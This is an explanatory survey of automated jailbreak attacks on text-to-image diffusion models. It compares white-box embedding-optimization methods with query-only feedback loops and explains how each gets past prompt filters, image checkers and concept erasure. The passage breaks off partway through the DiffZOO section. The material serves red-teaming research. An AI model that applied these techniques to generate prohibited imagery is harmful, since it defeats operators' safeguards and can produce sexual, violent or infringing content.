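# White-box embedding optimization and black-box feedback loops as attacks on text-to-image models

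## What does a text-to-image system let an attacker see?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most models in the research literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. The prompt guides each step. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and DALL·E, which OpenAI runs as a service. These models learn from huge collections of pictures from the web, so they can also produce pornography, gore and copies of protected work. Their owners add safeguards to prevent this.

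A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a forbidden image out of the system despite its safeguards. Researchers and companies look for jailbreaks so they can find the weak points first, a practice called red-teaming. People who want the forbidden images look for them too. Automated searches fall into two broad types. In a white-box search, the searcher can read the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of the part under attack and compute gradients through it, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. In a black-box search, the searcher can only send prompts and see what the system returns. Which kind of search is possible depends on what the system exposes.

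### From prompt to released image

Suppose a user asks for a violent scene. A fully guarded system first runs the request through a prompt filter, which checks the text before any image is generated. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Others are trained classifiers or large language models. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early automated attack on image generators, describes another type that uses embeddings, the vectors a network produces for a text. This filter blocks any prompt whose vector lies within a set distance of a forbidden phrase's vector. If the filter blocks the prompt, the user gets a refusal or a black image and the process stops.

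A prompt that passes goes to the text encoder, which turns it into an embedding that guides image generation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, a public network that matches images with captions, and some other models use T5, a language model. Later parts of the system receive only the encoder's output, so two prompts with nearly the same embedding produce much the same image, even if their wording is very different. Attacks that optimize embeddings depend on this similarity.

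Next comes the denoiser, which does the drawing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the arithmetic for Stable Diffusion. At each step t the denoiser predicts the noise in the current rough image z twice, once with the prompt's embedding c and once with an empty prompt ∅. It then combines the two predictions:

final prediction = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)], with α greater than 1.

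The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and α amplifies it. The model does all this in a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into an image at the end.

The system may then run the finished image through an image checker, a classifier that can block the image before it reaches the user. The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion compares the image's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them.

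Prompt filters and image checkers operate outside the model. A third kind of safeguard, concept erasure, changes the model or its sampling so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) groups the methods by the component they alter. Many retrain the denoiser, or only its cross-attention layers, where the text embedding enters the image computation. Some retrain the text encoder instead, and the retrained encoder also works in other models built around the same one. A third group leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes during sampling, either by modifying the guidance formula above or by editing the embedding before it reaches the denoiser.

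Unlike the two outside checks, an erased model always returns a picture instead of refusing, so an attacker has to check whether the forbidden content is in it. For this reason, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, counted how many prompts got past the filters, but for erased models measured how closely the image matched the original request.

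### What a download shows and a service hides

An attacker can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change, on their own machine. They can inspect the encoder, the denoiser, any image checker that comes with them, and the changes that erasure made. They can also leave the checker out.

An attacker who can reach a model only through its owner's service sees very little of its internals. Yang and colleagues state the usual assumption that the attacker sends a prompt, receives either an image or notice of a block, and sees neither the text embedding nor any gradient. Zhang and colleagues classify the defences of services such as Midjourney separately, as "black-box safeguards", because outsiders cannot examine them or even tell which kinds are present.

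An attacker may have white-box access to one part of a system and only black-box access to the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that several commercial platforms have run on Stable Diffusion. An attacker who knows this can inspect the service's text encoder but not its filters. DALL·E 2 was harder because OpenAI kept its CLIP encoder private, so Yang and colleagues used a smaller public CLIP model, hoping it would behave similarly. The text encoder is therefore often the part an outsider knows most about, and much of the attack literature starts there.

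### A ladder of access

Between owning the weights and seeing only refusals there are several intermediate positions. It helps to rank them by what the searcher can read.

The highest level of access is the full weights, including the denoiser. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, two attacks on concept-erased models, need this access because they work on the denoiser's noise predictions. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) also derived an attack of this type in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* and listed its drawbacks. The attacker must have both the protected model and an unprotected one, and the two must have similar enough architectures for their noise predictions to be comparable.

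At the next level of access down, the attacker has only the text encoder. Ring-A-Bell, the method that Hsu and colleagues recommend, builds its prompts by matching embeddings, without querying the target model. The text attack in *MMA-Diffusion* (2023) also works through an encoder, but it uses gradients, whereas Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the encoder's outputs.

At the next level down, the attacker has a surrogate encoder, a public model that stands in for the target's private one, and can query the target. SneakyPrompt, the standard example, embeds the forbidden request with a local encoder and gets images and refusals from the live system. When the target is an early Stable Diffusion model, the surrogate can be an exact copy of its encoder, which moves the attacker up a level of access without any change to the method.

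An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder can still query the system and use scores to guide a search. The service doesn't have to provide the scores, because the attacker can compute them from the returned images. In the threat model of *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025), the attacker feeds each returned image to a separate image-text matching model, which gives the cosine similarity between the image and the sensitive prompt. *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a query-only attack, does something similar with a classifier for inappropriate images.

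At the lowest level of access, the attacker learns only whether the prompt passed. That is one bit per attempt, and it does not show how close a blocked prompt came to passing. Attackers with more access are reduced to this level more often than one might expect, because a blocked prompt yields no image to score. Jiang and colleagues assign such prompts a score of zero. A method designed to learn from scores may therefore learn almost nothing from most of its attempts against a strict filter.

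### Why the papers disagree about labels

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too few to cover all these levels of access, and papers apply them differently. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses Ring-A-Bell as one of three black-box baselines for its own attack, JailFuzzer. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues), a benchmark that runs several attacks on the same models, puts Ring-A-Bell under white-box attacks in its experiments, although its review of earlier work calls the attack model-agnostic. Jiang and colleagues use a third label, "no-box", for attacks that send the target no queries while they build a prompt. Papers also classify MMA-Diffusion differently, and *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) includes it in a comparison "under a black box setting".

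| Source | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | black-box access to the target | not classified |
| Dong and colleagues | black-box | not among the baselines |
| Jin and colleagues | white-box | white-box |
| Zhang and colleagues | white-box | white-box |
| Dang and colleagues | black-box, but not strictly | white-box |
| Jiang and colleagues | no-box | no-box |
| Kim and Qi | no access to the denoiser | no access to the denoiser |

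Some of the inconsistency in how papers describe these attacks is carelessness. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, say that Ring-A-Bell optimizes by projected gradient descent, whereas Hsu and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm. But there is also a real disagreement about what counts as black-box, which Dang and colleagues state best. They argue that because CLIP's encoder is a component of Stable Diffusion, a method that works through that encoder already has access to part of the target and is not black-box in the strict sense. If the target uses a different encoder, the same method becomes a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds prompts on one model and hopes that they work on another.

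This seems right, and it means that whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on the target as well as the method. When Ring-A-Bell uses CLIP to attack Stable Diffusion 1.5, it exploits an exact copy of the target's text encoder. When the same prompts are sent to a model with a private encoder, they exploit only that encoder's resemblance to CLIP. Hsu and colleagues are also right that they need no access to the protected denoiser, which was the claim they cared about. For comparing results, it is more useful to ask which component the attacker could read, and whether the target contains it, than to rely on either label.

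### Passing the filters is not yet success

The word "success" is used just as loosely, and Jin and colleagues offer the most careful definitions. They describe a guarded system as three functions. The prompt checker Cp gives 1 if it lets a prompt through and 0 if it blocks it. The diffusion model D, which covers the encoder, the denoiser and any erasure, turns a prompt into an image. The image checker Ci gives 1 if it releases the image. Jin and colleagues also define two functions outside the system. A judge gives 1 if the image is in fact harmful, and an alignment function rates from 0 to 1 how well an image fits a prompt.

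Let p be a prohibited request and q the rewritten prompt that the attack makes from it. The attack succeeds when all four of these hold:

- Cp(q) = 1, so the prompt filter lets the rewritten prompt through;
- Ci(D(q)) = 1, so the image checker releases the picture;
- Judge(D(q)) = 1, so the picture is harmful;
- Align(p, D(q)) = 1, so it shows what the original request asked for.

The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that meet the first two conditions, whatever the image shows. The attack success rate, or ASR, also requires the third. (The fourth appears in the formal definition, but the benchmark's stated ASR leaves it out and reports alignment separately.)

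The bypass rate can be much higher than the rate of harmful images. The surest way past a filter is to remove whatever made the prompt objectionable, but the image then often loses it too. Yang and colleagues criticized general-purpose attacks on text classifiers for this, since those attacks aim only to evade the classifier, not to preserve the image. In the benchmark, one method that rewrites prompts with a language model got 57% of them past both checks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 8.25% produced a harmful image. For a model whose only safeguard is erasure, the bypass rate is uninformative because every prompt passes.

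By definition, an attack succeeds when the image checker labels the picture safe and the judge labels it harmful. If the same classifier did both jobs, no attack could succeed. If the judge is less accurate than the checker, most of the "successes" may be the judge's mistakes. Jin and colleagues therefore used a fairly weak detector as the checker and GPT-4o, which was much more accurate on their labelled images, as the judge. They also had people verify the harmful verdicts, which lowered the reported success rates by at most half a percentage point.

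Other papers separate these roles less strictly. Q16, an off-the-shelf image classifier, is one of the benchmark's image checkers. Dang and colleagues name it as a detector that could steer their search, and *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses it to measure success. Jiang and colleagues' "Judge" is a CLIP similarity between the image and the original request, which is closer to the benchmark's alignment function. *Reason2Attack* (2025) uses a vision-language model as the judge, on the grounds that existing classifiers recognize some of its categories of sensitive image poorly. According to a survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), some attack papers on language and image models still determine success by checking for refusal phrases, which measures bypass instead.

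ASR also depends on the number of images generated per prompt. Diffusion starts from random noise, so one prompt can give a harmful picture on one run and a harmless one on the next. ASR-N allows for this by generating N images per prompt and counting the prompt as a success if at least one image passes every check and shows the unsafe content. ASR-4 is common; both *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* and *Reason2Attack* use four images. If a prompt gives a qualifying image one time in five, and the runs are independent, it will count as a success under ASR-4 about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). That may be a fair measure for an attacker who can retry, but an ASR-4 from one paper and a single-image ASR from another are not comparable without correcting for the number of images.

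## How does embedding optimization find a prompt?

The denoiser receives only the prompt's embedding, so different wordings can produce much the same picture. In embedding optimization, the attacker writes a plain description of the picture they want, computes its embedding with a copy of the encoder, and searches for a different string of text with a similar embedding.

The same kind of search has harmless uses. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimizing text, uses it to recover prompts from pictures. An optimizer that researchers first used to jailbreak language models looks for text whose CLIP embedding matches that of a given image, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 then regenerates the image from that text. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, an early attack added five characters to an ordinary prompt, chosen to move the prompt's embedding as far as possible from its original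 position, and the model then drew something unrelated. The text attack in *MMA-Diffusion* instead moves the embedding towards a chosen target.

### The objective

An encoder doesn't read letters. It splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Write τ(p) for the embedding that the encoder produces for a prompt p. The objective in *MMA-Diffusion* is then

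maximize cos(τ(p_target), τ(p_adv)) over all token sequences p_adv,

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores how long the vectors are.

The formula doesn't require p_adv to be grammatical, to resemble the target, or even to consist of real words. *MMA-Diffusion* treats this freedom as an advantage, because a large vocabulary gives the search many sequences to choose from. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁷⁵ prompts of sixteen tokens. Some of them very probably have embeddings close to that of any given target, but there are too many to check one by one.

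### Why tokens are the difficulty

The gradient is the natural tool for a large search. Attacks on image classifiers follow it directly, since a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. This doesn't work for text, because each token has its own vector in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a slightly altered vector usually doesn't correspond to any token. A text search has to jump from one token's vector to another's, but the gradient is only reliable for short steps.

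One response is to optimize the vectors themselves instead of text. Researchers call the result a soft prompt, and call a prompt made of real tokens a hard prompt. The search can move a soft prompt in any direction the gradient points, but nobody can type the result, so the searcher has to run the model and insert the vectors directly. This works for testing whether a model can still draw a concept that was erased from it, but not for attacking a service that accepts only text. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang et al., 2023) points out that soft prompts also tend not to transfer from one model to another.

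The unrestricted search often does worse than the search for a text prompt, even though every hard prompt corresponds to some set of vectors. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports a test with ordinary pictures. Each method learned a prompt for a target image, and a separate, larger CLIP model compared the target with the image generated from that prompt. The eight-token text prompts scored between 0.60 and 0.71 in four comparisons, and the soft prompt of the same length scored between 0.41 and 0.55. Chin and colleagues ran both kinds against models with safeguards, and text exposed more failures in eleven of fourteen combinations of prompt layout, safeguard and subject.

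Neither paper establishes why. A likely reason is that free vectors can score well on the objective in regions that no real text maps to, where the denoiser was never trained to produce a sensible picture. Restricting the search to the vocabulary keeps the inputs similar to those the model was trained on.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* introduces a compromise called PEZ, which several attacks have used. PEZ maintains a set of continuous vectors. At every step, it rounds each one to the nearest token vector, computes the gradient at the rounded vectors, and uses it to update the continuous vectors. The small updates accumulate until a vector is closer to a different token, which changes the text.

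### Ranking swaps and then checking them

*MMA-Diffusion* handles the problem differently, with a search adapted from attacks on language models. It runs as follows:

1. Start with a sequence of random tokens.
2. For each position, treat every token in the vocabulary as a possible replacement, and use the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would raise the cosine.
3. Keep the highest-ranked tokens for each position.
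4. Sample a batch of candidate prompts from this pool.
5. Run each candidate through the encoder, compute its actual cosine with the target, and make the best one the new prompt. Then return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the gradient because testing every possible single-token replacement in a sixteen-token prompt would take nearly 800,000 runs of the encoder. One backward pass through the encoder estimates the effect of each replacement. Step 5 is necessary because these estimates can be badly wrong, as a small example with two-dimensional vectors shows.

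Suppose the target embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the current prompt's embedding is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.60. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the prompt's embedding is then (0, 0.8). Its first component is zero because slightly lengthening or shortening the current vector doesn't change its direction. The search estimates the gain from a swap by taking the dot product of the gradient and the change the swap would make to the embedding.

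| Swap | Change to the embedding | Estimated gain | New embedding | True cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1.5, 0.6) | 0.48 | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.23 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.40 | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 |

The gradient ranks swap A above swap B. But A's large negative first component, which the gradient estimate ignores, turns the vector away from the target, and the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.23. The estimate for A was impossible anyway, since 0.60 + 0.48 is 1.08 and a cosine can't exceed 1. Swap B also gains less than its estimate, but it raises the cosine to 0.89. A search that uses the ranking only to make a shortlist, then measures the actual cosines, therefore picks B, while a search that relied on the ranking alone would pick A and end up worse off than before.

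The estimates are even less reliable with real encoders. Each swap in the example simply adds a vector to the embedding. In CLIP, a new token passes through many layers and changes how the network processes the tokens around it, so the effect of a swap depends on the rest of the prompt.

Some of the method's strength seems to come from this search rather than from the objective. *MMA-Diffusion* tested the same cosine objective with three versions of the earlier attack that appended characters (a greedy search, a genetic search and a gradient-based search), and all three did much worse. However, those versions had to keep most of the target description fixed, with its sensitive words masked. MMA-Diffusion could choose every token, which probably explains some of its advantage.

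### Matching a concept instead of a description

MMA-Diffusion needs a full description of the target image, while Ring-A-Bell, the attack by Hsu and colleagues, targets a concept and can add it to any prompt. They suspect that an erased model may have learned to ignore the usual words for a concept while keeping other associations that lead to it. A search guided by the encoder's representation of the concept might find those associations.

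To represent the concept, they collect N pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without it. They subtract one embedding from the other in each pair and average the differences:

ĉ = (1/N) Σ [f(prompt with concept) − f(prompt without concept)],

where f is the text encoder. The averaging is meant to cancel whatever is particular to a single scene. Take snow as a harmless concept, and suppose that a village street with and without snow differs by (0.1, 0.5) while a mountain road with and without snow differs by (−0.1, 0.7). The average is (0, 0.6). The first components, which came from the particular scenes, have gone, and what remains is a direction for snow.

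The method then scales this direction by a strength η and adds it to the embedding of an ordinary prompt P, giving f(P) + η·ĉ. If a bridge has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), then with η = 1 the target for a snowy bridge is (0.9, 0.7). This target is a soft prompt, and it may not correspond exactly to any text. Ring-A-Bell searches for the token sequence of a chosen length whose embedding has the smallest squared distance from the target.

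Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm for this last step. It starts with random prompts and scores each by its distance from the target. It then creates new prompts by combining parts of existing ones and changing some tokens at random, and repeats this over many generations.

They also tried PEZ on the same objective, which isolates the effect of the search method better than the comparison in *MMA-Diffusion*. For violence, the genetic algorithm produced more forbidden images than PEZ on all eight models. For nudity, it did better on four models, PEZ did better on three, and they tied on one. So using gradients doesn't guarantee a better prompt, at least when the alternative can run many evaluations.

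The choice of prompt pairs also matters. Hsu and colleagues conclude that more pairs give a more general concept and a stronger attack, but their results only partly support this. For nudity, going from 10 pairs to 50 raised the success rate on every model. For violence, going from 20 pairs to 30 lowered it on seven of the eight. They attribute the drop to the first 20 pairs all involving blood, which Q16, the classifier that judged the images, detects especially well, while the extra ten added firearms and robbery. If they are right, the narrower direction looked stronger partly because Q16 was better at detecting the violence it produced.

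A concept direction is also less exact than a description. *MMA-Diffusion* criticizes Ring-A-Bell for offering little control over the details of the image. This matters to someone who wants a specific picture, but it matters little to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can still produce a category of image.

### Matching the denoiser's predictions

Both methods so far use only the encoder. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also use the denoiser, because erasure usually changes the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged.

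The reasoning behind them is easiest to follow in a derivation by Hsu and colleagues. Suppose the searcher has an unprotected model and a protected version of it. Given a forbidden prompt c, the unprotected model turns noise into an image through a series of intermediate pictures. The searcher wants a prompt c̃ that makes the protected model pass through the same series with similar probability. Minimizing the mismatch between the two probability distributions (their KL divergence) reduces to

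minimize Σ over steps t of the expected value of ‖ρ · [ε(z_t, c, t) − ε′(z_t, c̃, t)]‖²,

where ε is the unprotected denoiser's noise prediction, ε′ the protected one's, z_t the noisy picture at step t and ρ a weight. In words, both models look at the same noisy picture, and the search adjusts the second model's prompt until they agree on what the noise is.

P4D, by Chin and colleagues, is a special case of this that uses one randomly chosen step at a time instead of the whole sum. The unprotected model first generates an image from the forbidden prompt. P4D compresses this image and adds noise up to the chosen step. Both models then predict the noise, and P4D changes the protected model's prompt to bring its prediction closer to the unprotected model's, using the rounding technique from PEZ. Every 50 updates, the protected model generates an image from the current prompt, and P4D keeps the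 prompt whose image most resembles the original. One variant builds a fixed-length prompt from random tokens, and another keeps the original prompt and inserts new tokens among its words.

Chin and colleagues attacked safeguards that act during sampling, such as Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts. In all six comparisons, searching for prompts with the safeguard off and then testing them with it on exposed more failures than searching with it on. They call this effect "information obfuscation", by analogy with defences of image classifiers that seem strong only because they disrupt the attacker's gradients. If a search with the safeguard on finds no failures, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard works.

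*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents UnlearnDiffAtk, which does not need the unprotected model. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. To find which of several prompts best describes a picture, one adds known noise ε to the picture and has the model predict that noise under each prompt. The prompt that gives the smallest error is the best description. The attack therefore takes a picture x of the erased content and looks for the prompt c′ that minimizes the erased model's error in predicting the noise added to x.

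Let A(c′) be the model's expected error under the new prompt and B_j its error under some comparison prompt j. Maximizing the probability that c′ is the right description means minimizing Σ_j exp(A(c′) − B_j). Zhang, Jia and colleagues bound each term from above by ½exp(2A(c′)) + ½exp(−2B_j) and drop the half that doesn't contain c′. This leaves a simple objective:

minimize A(c′), the expected value of ‖ε − ε*(x_t | c′)‖²,

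where ε* is the erased model's noise prediction and x_t the picture with noise added up to step t. The bound makes the step look more approximate than it is. Since exp(A − B_j) = exp(A) · exp(−B_j), the whole sum equals exp(A(c′)) times a number that doesn't depend on c′, so for a fixed set of comparison prompts the smallest error gives the smallest sum exactly. None of the comparison prompts has to be chosen or evaluated.

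The search places three to five new tokens in front of the original prompt, adjusts them using the gradient of this error, and maps the result back to real tokens. The target picture doesn't have to come from the model under attack, or from any model. In one test against an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method did about as well when version 2.1 made the target pictures. The paper also shows examples that use pictures from the internet.

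It is unclear how much the unprotected model helps, because the two papers disagree. One of the baselines in Chin and colleagues' experiments has essentially the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk. It adds noise to a reference image and searches for a prompt under which the protected model predicts that noise. This baseline exposed fewer failures than P4D on all four protected models, and Chin and colleagues credit P4D's advantage to its use of both models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, however, found that UnlearnDiffAtk matched or beat P4D in most tests. The baseline writes a whole new prompt, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original and adds a few tokens to it. UnlearnDiffAtk also averages its error over 50 sampled steps, while the baseline uses a single arbitrary step. Either difference might matter more than the unprotected model does.

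| Method | What the search tries to match | How it searches | What the searcher must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMA-Diffusion* (text attack) | the embedding of a full description | token swaps ranked by gradient, then re-scored | the text encoder's weights |
| Ring-A-Bell | an ordinary prompt's embedding, shifted towards a concept | genetic algorithm | a text encoder to run; no gradients |
| P4D | an unprotected model's noise predictions | gradient steps with rounding to tokens | the protected model's weights and an unprotected model of similar design |
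| UnlearnDiffAtk | the noise added to a target picture | gradient steps with mapping to tokens | the protected model's weights and a picture of the erased content |

The closer an objective comes to the image, the more access it demands.

### What a matching embedding leaves out

A search can find a prompt whose embedding is close to the target and still not produce the image the searcher wants. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) show this with harmless subjects in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*. They put a cat, a dog, a bird and a person into each of 100 sentence templates, then embedded the prompts and the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them. The image embeddings clustered by subject, but the text embeddings did not. Prompts about different animals lay close together when they shared a template, so "a cat on a park bench" can be nearer to "a dog on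 a park bench" than to "a cat on a cliff". They say the likely reason is that the text encoder gives weight to every word, while an image embedding mostly reflects the main object.

Their remedy is to add a second target. Their attack, MMP-Attack, appends a few tokens to a prompt such as "a photo of car" so that the model draws a bird instead. It maximizes

cos(v, v_image) + λ · cos(v, v_text),

where v is the embedding of the whole prompt, v_text that of a plain description of the bird, and v_image the embedding that CLIP's image encoder gives to a photograph of one. The two can share one formula because CLIP learned to place matching pictures and captions near each other. The attack worked best when the text term had about a tenth of the weight of the image term, and much worse as the text term grew beyond that. Success here meant that the new object appeared and the old one was gone. MMP-Attack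 managed this in 81.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 43.2% for a version of MMA-Diffusion adapted to the task. That gap also reflects different search methods and a task MMA-Diffusion wasn't built for, so the effect of λ is the better evidence that text similarity alone is a poor guide.

The problem remains when the target is an image. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) compared several optimizers that search for text whose CLIP embedding is close to a picture's. The ones that raised this similarity most did comparatively poorly when judged on the images their prompts produced, or on how well the recovered text matched the original prompt. The paper calls the CLIP objective "a poor proxy" for finding prompts. It also found that a gradient-guided search and a random search both reached a good prompt within about 20 steps and then improved very slowly, which suggests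 that getting near the target embedding is relatively easy.

If concept erasure has retrained the denoiser to stop responding to a certain embedding, a prompt that reproduces that embedding perfectly will get the response the developers trained into the model. The attack then fails despite a perfect score on the objective. One of Chin and colleagues' comparisons fits this account. They ran a PEZ search that matched reference images in CLIP's embedding space without using the protected model. Against Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the denoiser, the search exposed failures for 12% of the prompts, compared with 51% for the fixed-length version of P4D. Against three safeguards that act during sampling and leave the weights alone, the two methods differed by at most about six percentage points. The test covers one type of content, but it suggests that encoder-only searches are weakest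 when the safeguard is inside the denoiser. When they do succeed there, it may be partly because the match is imperfect, in which case Ring-A-Bell's deliberate push along a concept direction makes some sense.

Matching noise predictions ties the search more closely to the image, but the target is still numerical agreement. Neither formula evaluates the finished image, so P4D pauses to generate images during the search, and both papers run separate classifiers on the results before counting any as a success.

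None of these objectives accounts for filters. A search for a prompt that matches the embedding of a forbidden description tends to use forbidden words, since they are often the tokens closest to the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, observe that the prompts such methods produce often contain explicit words that a simple blacklist would catch. When Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell's prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video generator Gen-2, the services blocked nearly all of them unless the researchers altered the sensitive words by hand.

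*MMA-Diffusion* accounts for the filter during the search. The method assumes that the filter relies on a word list, uses its own version of that list, and sets the gradient score of every token on it to minus infinity. This keeps those tokens off the shortlist in step 3, so the search has to approach the target with other tokens. The paper reports that this also got prompts past the learned moderators of two commercial services, although the objective doesn't target learned moderators. A classifier that reads the whole prompt may react to a combination of fragments that aren't individually on the list, or to text that doesn't resemble a human sentence.

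The image checker is a separate obstacle. It may be more likely to block the result when a prompt closely matches a forbidden description, because the prompt should then produce the kind of picture the checker is meant to catch. *MMA-Diffusion* deals with the checker through a second attack that doesn't involve the prompt. When the user uploads a picture for the model to edit, the attack makes small changes to that picture until the edited result falls below the checker's thresholds. To compute those changes, the attacker needs gradients through both the diffusion model and the checker.

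Attackers can add any safeguard to the search, as a constraint or an extra term, if they know what it is. They usually don't know what safeguards a hosted service uses.

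## How does a query-only feedback loop find a prompt?

A query-only search sends a prompt to the live system, with all its safeguards active, and uses the response to choose the next prompt. The searcher needs to know only whether an attempt failed, not what the safeguards are or whether the failure came from a word list, a classifier or a denoiser with the concept erased.

### The parts of the loop

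The loop has four parts. A proposer generates candidate prompts using a list of synonyms, a small neural network or a large language model. The target is the whole guarded system, which returns an image or a refusal. A scorer turns that response into a number, usually by running CLIP or a public image classifier on the searcher's own machine. An update rule uses the scores to adjust the proposer's next prompts.

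Suppose a service refuses to draw cats. (Yang and colleagues built such filters to show their results without offensive pictures.) The proposer replaces the word "cat", and the service draws an empty sofa. The image has low CLIP similarity to the original request, so the candidate scores low. Another replacement produces a sofa with a blurry, furry animal on it and scores higher. The update rule then makes candidates like the second one more likely. The loop ends when a score passes a threshold or the searcher runs out of queries.

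The methods differ most in their update rules, and the natural test of a rule is whether it does better than having none.

### What guessing alone would achieve

Suppose the proposer never learns, and each candidate succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05. The mean wait for a success is 1/p, or 20 queries. The chance of at least one success within n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for ten queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance passes one half at the fourteenth query and 95% at the fifty-ninth. So if one random candidate in twenty works, a loop that succeeds within ten queries 40% of the time has shown no sign of learning.

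A loop that learns should raise p, the chance that a query succeeds. If it raises p from 0.05 to 0.15 after five failures, the chance of success within ten queries becomes 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.85⁵, about 66%, and the average number of queries needed falls from 20 to about 10. This is possible only if similar prompts tend to get similar results. If the successes are scattered at random among the candidates, no update rule can do better than guessing.

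The baseline also assumes that every request is equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.10 and the other half can't succeed at all. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of success within ten queries drops to 33%. An average query count taken only over successful searches would leave out the requests that can't succeed.

The cleanest check is therefore to run the same proposer with the same number of prompts, but without using the scores. Few papers do this, but Dang and colleagues did, and their result appears below.

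### Learning which tokens to substitute

SneakyPrompt, the attack by Yang and colleagues, replaces only the words in a request that are likely to trigger a block. It finds them with a list of sensitive words. If nothing on the list matches, it deletes each word in turn, runs a text classifier on what remains, and picks the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score most.

A small recurrent network, called the policy, then builds a replacement for each of these words out of fragments from CLIP's vocabulary. It chooses the fragments one after another, giving every possible fragment a probability. The target receives the resulting prompt, and the policy gets a reward r:

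- if the prompt passes, r = the cosine between the returned image's embedding and the original request's embedding;
- if the system blocks it, r = −q / (10Q), where q is the number of the current attempt and Q is the most attempts allowed.

(The preprint's pseudo-code has these two cases the wrong way round, but its equation and its text agree.)

The surrogate encoder supplies the request's embedding. The policy then updates its weights through a simple form of reinforcement learning, reducing the loss −r · ln P, where r is the reward and P is the probability the policy gave to the fragments it chose. Reducing this loss raises P when r is positive and lowers it when r is negative.

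The penalty for a block starts close to zero and never exceeds 0.1, while the images that passed had an average similarity to the request between 0.27 and 0.29. A pass therefore affects the policy about three times as strongly as the largest penalty. This seems sensible because a refusal rules out only a few fragments among thousands. After several refusals in a row, SneakyPrompt stops adjusting the fragments and replaces one more word of the request.

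When Yang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, a different CLIP model worked nearly as well as a surrogate encoder as an exact copy of the target's text encoder. Both versions got past the checker every time and needed about 9.5 queries on average, though the exact copy gave images somewhat closer to the intended ones. The approximate surrogate was probably good enough because it only helps to grade images that the real target has generated, whereas in embedding optimization a poor surrogate misdirects the whole search.

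It is harder to tell how much the policy learns. Against the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a brute-force search over the same kind of fragments took about 1,094 queries, more than a hundred times as many as the learning version. But the brute-force search goes through the candidates and returns the best one, while the learning version stops once it finds one that is good enough. Yang and colleagues credit early stopping as well as the policy.

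SneakyPrompt needed 2.3 queries on average against a simple word list. A network that has received one or two rewards can't have learned much, so nearly all of that success must come from the proposer, which replaces a listed word with a string that isn't on any list. The network had more chance to learn against a trained text classifier, where the average was about 20 queries.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

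An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still estimate one. The usual method, a finite difference, moves an input slightly up, then slightly down, and compares the two results. Researchers call optimization with such estimates zeroth-order because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

DiffZOO applies this to the choice of words. A language model first suggests a set of synonyms for each token of a prompt. DiffZOO then gives every token position i a weight zᵢ, which is the probability of replacing that token, and gives every synonym a weight that sets how often to choose it. It draws actual prompts at random according to these weights. The loss L is the distance between an image classifier's output and the label "inappropriate", so a lower loss means a more successful attack. For the replacement weights, Dang and colleagues estimate the slope as

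∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ Σₖ [L(zᵢ + δₖ) − L(zᵢ − δₖ)] / 2δₖ,

where each δₖ is a small random step. The synonym weights have a formula of the same form.

Suppose one position has weight 0.5 and the step is 0.1. The loss is 0.70 with the weight at 0.6 and 0.80 with the weight at 0.4. The estimated slope is (0.70 − 0.80) / 0.2 = −0.5, so replacing this token more often should reduce the loss, and the method raises the weight. But each loss comes from a randomly generated image. If chance alone can move a score by 0.1, the estimate could have been zero or positive, so DiffZOO has to average over many pairs.

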